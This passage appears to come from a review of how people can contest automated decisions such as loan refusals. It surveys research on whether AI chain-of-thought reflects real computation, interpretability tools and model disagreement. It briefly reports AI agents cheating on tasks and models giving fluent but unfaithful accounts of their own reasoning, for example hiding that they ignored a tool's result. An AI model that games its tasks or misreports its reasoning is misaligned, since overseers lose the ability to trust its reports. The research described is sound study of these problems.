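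Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted cue or altered file. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary test questions, for example by checking whether a model argued for the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers.

### Whether the written steps matter

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on sentiment and mathematics tasks. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Models trained specifically to reason depended more on their written steps, but some models that merely produce reasoning text did not.

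Such results are hard to interpret. A model may have several internal routes to the same answer, so it can use a step and still be able to reach the answer without it. Barez and colleagues also warn that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer might change because the text is odd rather than because the missing step mattered.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Suppose the model's reasoning about the loan is "Her debt ratio is 40%, our limit is 35%, so refuse":

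- *Causal relevance*: reversing a step, for instance to a limit of 45%, should change the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the refusal should result from this reasoning and not from something else in the file.
- *Completeness*: the text should include every critical cause, so it fails if the missed payment was one.
- *Soundness*: the steps should follow proper standards, such as logic and the lender's actual limit.

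They treat soundness more loosely than the others, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. An applicant would want that report, since she could use the flaws in the reasoning to appeal.

### Tracing the computation

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them in many layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, gets from a prompt to a particular word. It uses *attribution graphs*, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper.

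A single artificial neuron usually serves many purposes, so the researchers first built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million *features*. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The graph shows, for one prompt and one output word, which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the output. The researchers delete the weak connections, label the features and group related ones by hand. The graph also contains *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret.

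Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to give "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers then checked this pathway in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

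In the best-known example, the model was asked for 36 + 59 and answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum as near 92 and another that used a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers did not find it in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

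The explanation was fluent and its arithmetic was correct. A refusal letter could fail in the same way if the model had learned what credit officers usually write.

A medical example is more like a decision about a person. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model had to name one other symptom to ask about. It named visual disturbances. The graph showed that the pregnancy contributed most, and the blood pressure second most, to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fitted another diagnosis. A similar graph for the loan could in principle show whether the missed payment or the debt ratio contributed more to the word "refuse".

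These graphs cover little of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. The model's computation would be much harder to trace for a loan file with several hundred entries than for a sentence about Dallas.

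Tracing also takes a lot of work, which makes it hard to use routinely. Someone has to train a replacement model, interpret each graph and confirm it with experiments, all of which requires access to the original model's internals. A lender that rents a model from a provider usually has no such access. Tracing is therefore more realistic for a provider investigating a recurring fault than for a lender answering individual complaints. Even with a complete graph, someone would still have to turn the active features into grounds that an appeal body can assess.

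### Turning activations into text

Newer methods try to make activations readable without a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, V, turns an activation h into a paragraph of text. The second, R, sees only that paragraph and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

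‖h − R(V(h))‖²

If the second model can rebuild the activation well, the paragraph must contain much of the same information. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose correct answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The paragraphs suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. A loan reviewer might need similar information, because the lender's log could show that the model had consulted the credit register even though the model had ignored the result.

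However, the paragraphs contain many false statements, including invented quotations from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards a paragraph for allowing reconstruction rather than for being true. It compares this with chain of thought, where training rewards the right answer whether or not the written steps led to it.

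*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much this matters. A scoring model that used the paragraphs always ranked a true account of an activation above accounts of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation containing one to four false claims, the model ranked the true account higher only 56–64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The outcome of a loan dispute could depend on a single false claim of this kind.

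Someone appealing a decision also needs to know whether a particular item caused it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with the correct option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the misleading mark to find out whether the mark had caused the error. Another model then had to work this out from the autoencoder's paragraph alone. Their improved method did better on most of their tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript.

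Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a similar result with three tools that read activations, including the method just described and the *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one takes 10 hours on a high-end chip for a small model and 90 hours for a large one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vagueness among their faults. In the 2026 study of the three tools, an AI agent had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The paragraphs often described both the item and the behaviour, but when the item had caused the behaviour, they stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

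Karvonen and colleagues got their correct answers by changing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers gave two of the code's parameters neutral names, it did so in 1 of 30. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one to two dollars.

The same procedure would work for the loan, but the lender would need to run the file perhaps 30 times with the missed payment and 30 times without it, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. If refusals fell from 27 to 3 when the missed payment was removed, it mattered, even if the letter gave a different reason. The lender would also have to remove every other trace of the missed payment from the second set of runs, such as a comment about "past arrears", or the comparison would be misleading.

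Training may make models better at explaining themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour, and the models also improved on unfamiliar prompts. But training them to write open-ended explanations, which a refusal letter requires, gave mixed results.

### Evidence or explanation

Korbak and colleagues (2025) and Emmons and colleagues (2025) defend stated reasoning as useful evidence. Barez and colleagues summarise this argument and accept part of it. If a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results, the text is part of the computation and the answer depends on it. An incomplete account is also enough for a person checking for misconduct if it sometimes reveals a problem, as it did when other researchers used stated reasoning to catch AI agents cheating on their tasks.

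This argument depends on how difficult the task is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies the role of difficulty by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and measuring their effect on what follows. A model probably doesn't need written steps to assess a loan application with four numbers, but is more likely to need them for a disability claim with sixty pages of conflicting medical reports. Even then, the steps can be incomplete. A model might need to write out the medical history and still be influenced by the claimant's poor spelling without mentioning it.

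Barez and colleagues argue that stated reasoning should not count as an explanation until someone has tested it. They worry that people already rely on it too much. In their sample of 1,000 research papers that use chain of thought, 21.7% made claims that depend on the stated reasoning reflecting the model's real computation, and in medicine the share was 40%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that cue experiments can wrongly count an incomplete explanation as unfaithful. Any explanation in ordinary language compresses the process it describes, so leaving out a cue does not make the rest false. This is a fair objection to dismissing the whole explanation as false, but it helps the loan applicant very little, because the omitted item may be the one she could prove wrong.

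Barez and colleagues defend demanding more of a model than of an official, although officials can rationalise too. They argue that people can be cross-examined against documents, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning without such a check. They add that researchers may be able to inspect a model's activations but not an official's brain.

Korbak and colleagues' view implies that the reviewer of an appeal should obtain the full reasoning, not just the letter. If the reasoning mentions a missed payment, the applicant has enough to trigger a review, even if the payment turns out not to have caused the refusal. On Barez and colleagues' view, the lender could not present the same reasoning as its account of why it refused her unless it had also tested it, for instance by rerunning her file. Tested reasoning fits the EU Court's demand for the principles "actually applied" better than untested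 reasoning does.

Under both views, if the reasoning never mentions the applicant's religion or her spelling, the lender cannot conclude that they did not affect the decision. If the lender can still run the same model on the same file, both views lead to much the same procedure, in which the reviewer uses the text to decide what to test and reruns the model to get the evidence. If the provider has withdrawn that version of the model, a reviewer who follows Korbak and colleagues could still give the text some weight, particularly in a complicated case, while one who follows Barez and colleagues would have to treat the refusal as unexplained.

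## Which evidence can overturn a decision

Rerunning a loan file can show that a missed payment caused the refusal, but a missed payment is often a good reason to refuse a loan. To get the decision reversed, the applicant has to show that the lender made a mistake, and the evidence she needs depends on the kind of mistake.

| Possible error | How it might look in a loan refusal | What the applicant would need to see |
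|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The missed payment belongs to someone else | The recorded inputs, and the result with the correct ones |
| A forbidden ground | A man with the same file would have got the loan | The result with her sex changed |
| A pattern that does not fit her | People with a new address often default, but she has moved once in twenty years | The pattern, and a way to add facts that the model lacks |
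| An arbitrary choice of model | Equally accurate models would have approved her | Those models' decisions on her file |
| A wrong rule | The cutoff shuts out many people who would repay | The rule, and its results for all applicants |

### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. By that aim, the correct decision is to approve applicants who would repay (y = 1) and reject those who would not (y = 0).

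The lender cannot observe y in advance, so it relies on features x, such as income and debts. Among people with the same features, a share p(x) will repay. The lender picks a threshold τ, and the features warrant approval if p(x) > τ. By picking a threshold, the lender accepts that it will sometimes refuse a person who would have repaid.

But the lender does not know p(x) either. It applies a model's estimate, p̂, to the features in its file, x̃, which may contain mistakes. It actually approves if p̂(x̃) > τ.

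Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 85% of people with the applicant's true features repay, so she should be approved. With the false missed payment in her file, the model estimates 70%, and the lender refuses. If she later lost her job and could not have repaid, the refusal would have spared the lender a default by luck, but it would still have been wrong given her true features when she applied.

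Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can contest a decision. The table starts with the strongest ground for a reversal.

| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The refusal misjudges whether she would repay | Facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The refusal differs from what her features warrant | Incorrect inputs, or disagreement among equally good models |
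| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Most disputes never reach a court, so it helps the applicant to argue from principles that the lender already accepts. A lender that stands by its aim and its threshold should reverse a refusal once the applicant proves an error at either of the top two levels. This approach leaves out objections to the principles themselves, such as a complaint that an 80% threshold is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues also set discrimination aside, because other researchers have already studied it at length.

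### What a surprising explanation proves

People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb. They expect similar applicants to get the same decision, a higher income not to hurt an applicant's chances, and certain facts to be enough to justify a decision. When an explanation breaks such a rule, the model seems to have made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the rule is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's.

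The counterexamples use a single feature x between 0 and 1. If x is the true chance of repayment and the threshold is 0.5, the lender should approve everyone with an x of at least 0.5. A faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75, because its estimate of that chance rises until x = 0.5 and then falls.

- The model refuses an applicant at 0.20, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at 0.26. Such a small difference should not matter, so there is an error, but the error is the approval at 0.26. Her own refusal is correct.
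- For an applicant at 0.60, LIME finds that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the wrong way round. The estimates around her are wrong, but everyone within 0.1 of her gets the right decision.
- For an applicant at 0.55, Anchors finds the rule that anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets approval. A credit officer may know that any value below 0.5 is reason enough to refuse. The model is then wrong about an applicant at 0.49, but right about the one at 0.55.

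Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in the German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Asking for more money should not help, but the conflict does not show whether the tree should have approved the smaller loan or refused the larger one. The researchers had deliberately let the tree grow without limits, and it was 68% accurate, whereas approving everyone would have been 70% accurate. A better model would probably have fewer such faults, but most models have some.

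A surprising explanation may still be enough to start a review, which is the lower of Huang and Grote's two standards of evidence.

### Forbidden grounds and selective answers

A counterfactual can prove more if it changes a characteristic that the lender must not use. If the lender would have approved a man with the same file, the decision is faulty because it depended on the applicant's sex, and she does not have to show that she would repay. Huang and Grote think that such a counterfactual can be enough on its own as grounds for demanding a reversal.

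A person usually needs more than the counterfactual to overturn a decision. Employers whose algorithm took account of a personality test rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs. A discrimination lawsuit followed. The relevant counterfactual was whether a better test score would have got him an interview. If so, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show that it was irrelevant. Another candidate with the same score and counterfactual but worse reports might have had no case.

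More work experience might also have got Behm an interview. An employer that told him only this would be telling the truth but withholding the fact he needed. The philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call such selective disclosure "explanation hacking". They would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision went against them. Huang and Grote reply that this requirement is too weak, because the main reason for a rejection can be lawful even when a candidate of another race would have got the job. They think people should be able to rely on any counterfactual in which changing a forbidden feature would reliably have reversed the decision, even if a smaller change to another feature would also have reversed it.

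Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. An employer's model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if her file is changed to say only that she is white or only that she is a man, but accept her if both are changed. If each protected characteristic has one alternative, there are three combinations of changes to test for two characteristics, 31 for five, and 1,023 for ten.

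### Wrong inputs

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a decision is epistemically contestable if the recorded features are wrong and the model reverses its output when given the true ones. Their proof assumes that the model is correct. This is a strong assumption, but a lender that relied on the model to refuse a loan can hardly dispute it.

The loan applicant therefore has to show that the missed payment is not hers and that she would have got the loan without it. For the first step, the lender could print the four inputs to its formula in the refusal letter. She would quickly notice the line "Missed payments: 1", even without knowing the formula's weights.

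Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, a fictional first-time buyer whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio in her file is wrong because of a clerical slip, an outdated record or a faulty calculation. A counterfactual that stated the ratio she needed would expose the mistake, because she could work out that her actual ratio was already lower. But such errors are random, so the bank cannot know in advance which counterfactual would reveal one.

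Record-keeping errors have also led to parole denials for some prisoners who had made substantial progress, according to an investigation cited in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026).

A list of inputs has limits too. Aisha could check her ratio only if the list contained the calculated figure as well as her income and debts. Nobody could check an entry such as "customer segment 14" without an explanation of what it means.

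### Letting people question the model

For the second step, someone has to run the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which lets the affected person choose a limited set of alternative inputs and see the outputs. The loan applicant needs only one query, using the same file with the missed payments removed.

Huang and Grote also recommend a limited number of queries, but doubt that most people would know what to ask. They compare the affected person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but cannot tell which matter until a doctor asks the right questions. A caseworker who knew the model and had seen earlier challenges could help in the same way, for instance by suggesting that Behm test the effect of his personality score. They could test the most plausible suspicions first, or spread the queries over different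 kinds of features.

The lender has to limit the number of queries because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer sensitive information from it. Privacy protections also work only up to a certain number of queries. The lender could reduce the risk by answering only "approve" or "refuse", which would be enough for the loan applicant, instead of giving a score. A competitor could still pool the answers given to hundreds of applicants, so a limit per person does not eliminate the risk.

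Another objection is that people who understand a model can game it. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find this easier, so gaming could worsen inequality over time. The objection is stronger against advice on recourse than against contesting, because proving that a missed payment belongs to someone else isn't gaming the lender. A lender worried about gaming could restrict queries to protected characteristics and to corrections the applicant can support with evidence.

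Caseworkers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. *Can large language models help solve the cost problem for the right to explanation?* (Munch and Bjerring, 2025) considers whether language models could make explanations cheaper. A chatbot could plausibly help an applicant choose her queries, but the answers would still have to come from the scoring model. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organisation that cannot afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all.

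### Facts that the model did not consider

A decision can be wrong even if the inputs are correct and the model is as good as it can be, because the model uses only a fixed set of features. For example, a detection program may flag a student for cheating when her drafts, handwritten notes and version history show that she wrote the essay herself. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence* if adding them to the known features moves the probability to the other side of the threshold.

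Huang and Grote give an example of a pattern that does not fit the person. A hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the rating depends on his diet. That is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. To challenge the rating, he has to know about anaemia, his own illness and the iron in vegan food, and connect all three.

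A lender usually cannot rerun its model with a fact that the model has no input for. Suppose another applicant did miss a payment, but only because her bank failed to carry out a transfer. The loan formula counts missed payments and ignores their causes. She would have to persuade an officer that people in her position repay as reliably as people with a clean record. Freiesleben and colleagues note that in such cases the affected person, instead of the decision-maker, has to do the explaining, and that these cases often end in negotiation.

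They also offer a theorem that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 75% chance of repaying and the lender requires 70%. It approves them all, and 25 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 90% chance and the other 50 only 60%. The lender refuses the second group, 30 of whom would have repaid, and 5 people in the first group default, so the number of mistakes rises from 25 to 35. The lender is still better off, because a 70% threshold implies that it considers a default more than twice as bad as a lost customer. But it now wrongly refuses 30 people. Applicants are therefore safer when they have a right to submit facts of their own choosing than when the lender collects whatever it likes.

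### Disagreement among equally good models

Developers make many choices when they train a model, such as which past loans to include, which settings to use and which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about the same person. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*, and they call a group of such models a Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that if one model refuses someone and an equally accurate one would approve them, that person may have grounds to question the decision.

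Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a minimum probability of error:

P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 38 of them approve the applicant. If her features warrant approval, 62 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 38 are. At least 38 are wrong in either case, so the estimate is 0.38.

The bound assumes that the inputs are correct and that the lender's model is a random draw from the models its development process could have produced. It therefore does not apply if the lender has good reason to consider its model better than the others. The lender also must not select the comparison models with this applicant in mind, because it could pick ones that agree.

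The 0.38 is the risk of drawing a model that is wrong about her, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If her features warrant refusal, the lender happened to draw a model that was right about her.

The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few models. If two models each have an even chance of approving her, the estimate is 0 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree, which averages 0.25 instead of the true 0.5. Even a large set of models would not help the applicant whose record falsely shows a missed payment, because all 100 would receive the same false entry and might all refuse her.

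Equally accurate models may disagree often or not at all. If 100 models all misjudge the same 20% of applicants, they never disagree. If each model still misjudges 20% but the errors are spread evenly, 20 models misjudge each applicant, so 20 × 80 = 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs of models disagree about each applicant. Two randomly chosen models then agree 68% of the time, which a theorem of Singh and Castillo shows is the minimum.

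Singh and Castillo found much more agreement in practice. Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scoring systems with similar error rates and tested them on people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and two randomly chosen systems agreed 91% of the time, even though their weights differed considerably. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. Earlier studies of other data often found more disagreement, perhaps because the systems they compared only had to be similarly accurate. Singh and Castillo's systems also had to have similar error rates across groups and scores that never rise when a prisoner makes progress.

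*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation as Freiesleben and colleagues and calls the result the *conflict ratio*. It shows that a lender could estimate this ratio without millions of models. In data about criminal defendants, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for a complete set of more than two million trees. The 500 trees were informative because the researchers had varied the training data as well as the settings. A conflict ratio of zero is weak evidence that a decision is reliable, because the models may be too similar.

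The ratio also depends on which models count as equally good. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's 77.6%. A lender could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not as good as its own.

Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that providers give deployers a tool for calculating the ratio for each person. They base this on the AI Act's postponed duty to document accuracy "for specific persons", but acknowledge that the Act does not explain how to choose those persons.

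### What to do when models disagree

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because people automatically get what a successful objection would have won them. On the test data, the policy wrongly predicted that 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 43.0% for their basic scoring model. But it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the basic model.

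They defend the policy for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the individual. It would suit lending less well. A lender following it would have to approve any applicant whom even one of 100 models approved, and adding models could only make the lender more lenient.

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend the more cautious response of sending disputed cases to a person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that this eliminates measurable disagreement among the models in medical data, but it does not test whether patients do better as a result. Two credit officers might also disagree about the same file. If 38 of 100 models approve an applicant, the lender has good reason to ask her for more information, but not yet to reverse its decision.

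### Testing whole systems instead

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that individuals have a right to an explanation, though some philosophers doubt this. She defends the right because it protects *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan one's life around their rules and get mistakes corrected. She starts from Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can neither obey the rules nor prove his innocence. She limits the right to institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, which can include private ones. Correcting mistakes also matters for planning, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if an uncorrected error can undo the effort.

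The right she proposes would give people free access to experts who explain an institution's rules and how different factors affect outcomes across the population. From these explanations, the loan applicant could learn that missed payments lower a score, but would still need her own file to find out that the lender had recorded one.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable, but argues that opaque systems may be unable to provide the kind people want, particularly reasons. Taylor also argues that people have no right to an explanation, even a valuable one, if providing it is too great a burden, and recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. One of Taylor's examples is the automated grading that replaced final exams for many British pupils in 2020. It took account of each school's expected performance, which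 lowered the grades of pupils at weaker schools. A pupil whose record was accurate could still receive an unfair grade, because the rule itself was at fault.

Huang and Grote describe two further alternatives. Grote and Paulo (2025) favour a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe, because laypeople rarely have the statistical and specialist knowledge to use explanations of algorithms. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary from MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, gives their view that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

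*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) emphasises that fair procedure matters as well as outcomes. It opposes uses of AI that leave people only to check its outputs, but accepts opaque systems in a supporting role if the decision-maker can still explain the decision. Huang and Grote object that the alternatives to individual explanations leave people without a way to act on their own behalf.

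How much an audit can show depends on the kind of error, as does the force of Edwards and Veale's doubts about individual rights. An outside tester could run 10,000 loan files through the system twice, changing only each applicant's sex, and find a small bias that no individual could detect. But an audit showing that 1% of the register's entries belong to the wrong person would not reveal whether the applicant's entry was one of them, unless the auditors had checked her file.

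The objections about cost and expertise apply most strongly to evidence such as conflict ratios or dozens of queries, and much less to a list of four inputs, which costs almost nothing to send and takes no statistical training to read. Outside testers could make such lists more useful by checking whether lenders send them and whether applicants who prove a mistake get a new decision.

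## What affected people and human reviewers do with explanations

A list of the four inputs to the loan formula would help the applicant only if she read it, noticed the missed payment and persuaded somebody to act on her objection. Most experiments on explanations only ask people whether they feel informed, because a questionnaire can measure that in a few minutes. Testing whether people understand a decision takes longer, and testing whether they notice an error requires a decision that contains one. Hardly any researchers have followed people through a real challenge.

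One of these outcomes does not guarantee the next. The letter that falsely blamed a fixed-term contract might leave the applicant feeling fully informed. A truthful letter about her ten months at the address might be easy to understand but still not lead her to the namesake's missed payment. Yurrita and Balayn (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, criticise most studies of perceived fairness for treating explanations as ends in themselves. They want researchers to judge explanations in relation to the right to contest, and think people also need to know why an organisation built and deployed the system.

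### Feeling informed

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an experiment in which 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused her an online loan. The story had 24 versions. In some, the bank explained the refusal, and in some, an employee checked the cases in which the system's confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to appeal, could send more information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again. The loan was for a house in some versions and a holiday in others.

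An explanation strongly improved people's ratings of how fairly the bank had informed Kim. A right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, by about the same amount whether or not there was an explanation. The employee's check had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and it slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias. People's views of the procedure predicted how fair they found the decision overall about three times as strongly as their views of the information did.

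Participants did not think Kim had a say in the process, even when she could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated her say at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal that let her add information and −0.65 with an appeal decided by a new person. Many wanted Kim to be able to talk to somebody at the bank.

The experiment measured only perceptions. Participants judged a refusal given to a stranger, typically in under eight minutes, and the story contained no error for them to find.

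A second experiment found that human involvement did matter to people. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave 223 participants a scenario in which a city looked for illegal holiday lettings, either fully automatically or with an official involved. Participants considered the decision-maker more able and more benevolent when an official took part, and those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also considered the process fairer. The results may differ from Kim's because of the human's role, since the bank employee in Kim's story stepped in only when the system was unsure.

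Neither experiment measured whether the human corrected anything. A lender could therefore make its process look better by adding an officer who never changes a decision.

### Understanding

People's confidence is a poor guide to how much they have understood. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people half an hour to question a researcher about either an Austrian algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of employment or a wristband that detects when an elderly person falls. They then asked the participants to vote on whether to adopt the system. The participants included jobseekers, job counsellors, pensioners and care workers, few of whom knew much about AI.

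Participants became more confident in their vote after the explanations, but they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to rely on someone else's understanding instead. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how something works, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. A lender that asked its customers whether its letters were clear could easily measure this illusion instead of their understanding.

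People's questions depended on how dangerous the system seemed to them. Those who saw high risks asked why anyone intended to use it, and those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Nobody had an individual decision to contest, so the study cannot show whether the same people would have found a mistake in their own file.

Lawyers also struggled with explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) collected nine questionnaires from legal experts on data protection and interviewed six experts. The experts played a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations of two loan refusals, one correct and one mistaken. The explanations came from SHAP, the counterfactual tool DiCE and LORE, which gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

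| Explanation | What the experts thought of it |
|---|---|
| SHAP for the model as a whole | Hard to understand, and no use for contesting because it said nothing about the customer |
| SHAP for this refusal | Confusing as a chart; opinions split evenly on whether it would help the customer contest |
| DiCE | Unclear to an average customer, but a small majority thought it would help her contest |
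| LORE | Clear to some and baffling to others; too little about the reasons |

Several experts would have preferred plain text to charts. One pointed out that a customer could use the DiCE explanation to check whether the bank had entered her data correctly, as the loan applicant needs to do. The experts' answers hardly differed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. They judged how useful the explanations seemed, and the researchers did not test whether a customer could use one to discover the mistake. The ranking of the methods is tentative because there were so few experts, but the complaints about charts and missing reasons recur throughout.

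In the holiday-letting interviews by Yurrita and colleagues, 21 people received a mock warning letter and an information sheet with scores such as "Street code +3.87". All of them wanted to know why the system had flagged them. One asked for a concrete reason and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The scores did not tell them what they had done wrong, which may explain why such numbers disappoint people.

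What people would have contested depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with little knowledge would have disputed whether the decision was correct or lawful, and mostly did not care how the system worked because they could not use that information. Those with more knowledge also thought of bias and privacy. Only people with experience of fairness in AI would have questioned the scores or how the city had developed the system. An explanation that consists of scores is therefore most useful to people who already know how to challenge them.

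According to Yurrita Semperena, a few interviewees said they would have ignored the information sheet outside the study, although some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. A lender that puts its explanation, such as a missed payment, on a linked web page cannot assume that the applicant has seen it.

### Winning a challenge

A person can win a challenge without understanding the decision. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied applications for land deeds near Chennai in India and for subsidised housing near Boston in the United States. They spoke to 29 people near Chennai and 15 near Boston, including applicants, charity workers, lawyers and officials. Neither process involved an algorithm, but people challenging automated decisions would face the same obstacles.

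A housing authority refused priority status to a woman near Boston, who appealed and won. She told researchers she still did not understand why the authority had turned her down. Her case manager had understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal. Another case manager found that housing staff were asking a client for information that state rules did not require, which could have led to an unjustified refusal for someone without papers.

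Near Chennai, applicants who went to the government office on their own learned nothing about the procedure, even after several visits. Some women were afraid to speak to officials alone, and a clearer letter would not have removed that fear. Residents of one village believed that a local leader had put them lower on the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. Coordinators from a local charity went with applicants to meetings and kept asking about their files.

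Karusala and colleagues conclude that clear information is necessary but not enough. They call the missing help *accompaniment*, a term from community health care for helping someone with a task until that person considers it finished. The holiday-letting interviewees wanted similar help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They also thought a group could more realistically challenge the system itself, because its members could compare their cases and find a repeated error.

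The next table compares what the studies measured.

| Study | Feeling informed | Understanding | Spotting an error | Winning a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's loan, 267 people | Yes, with perceived fairness | No | No | No |
| Holiday-letting checks, 223 people | Perceived fairness only | No | No | No |
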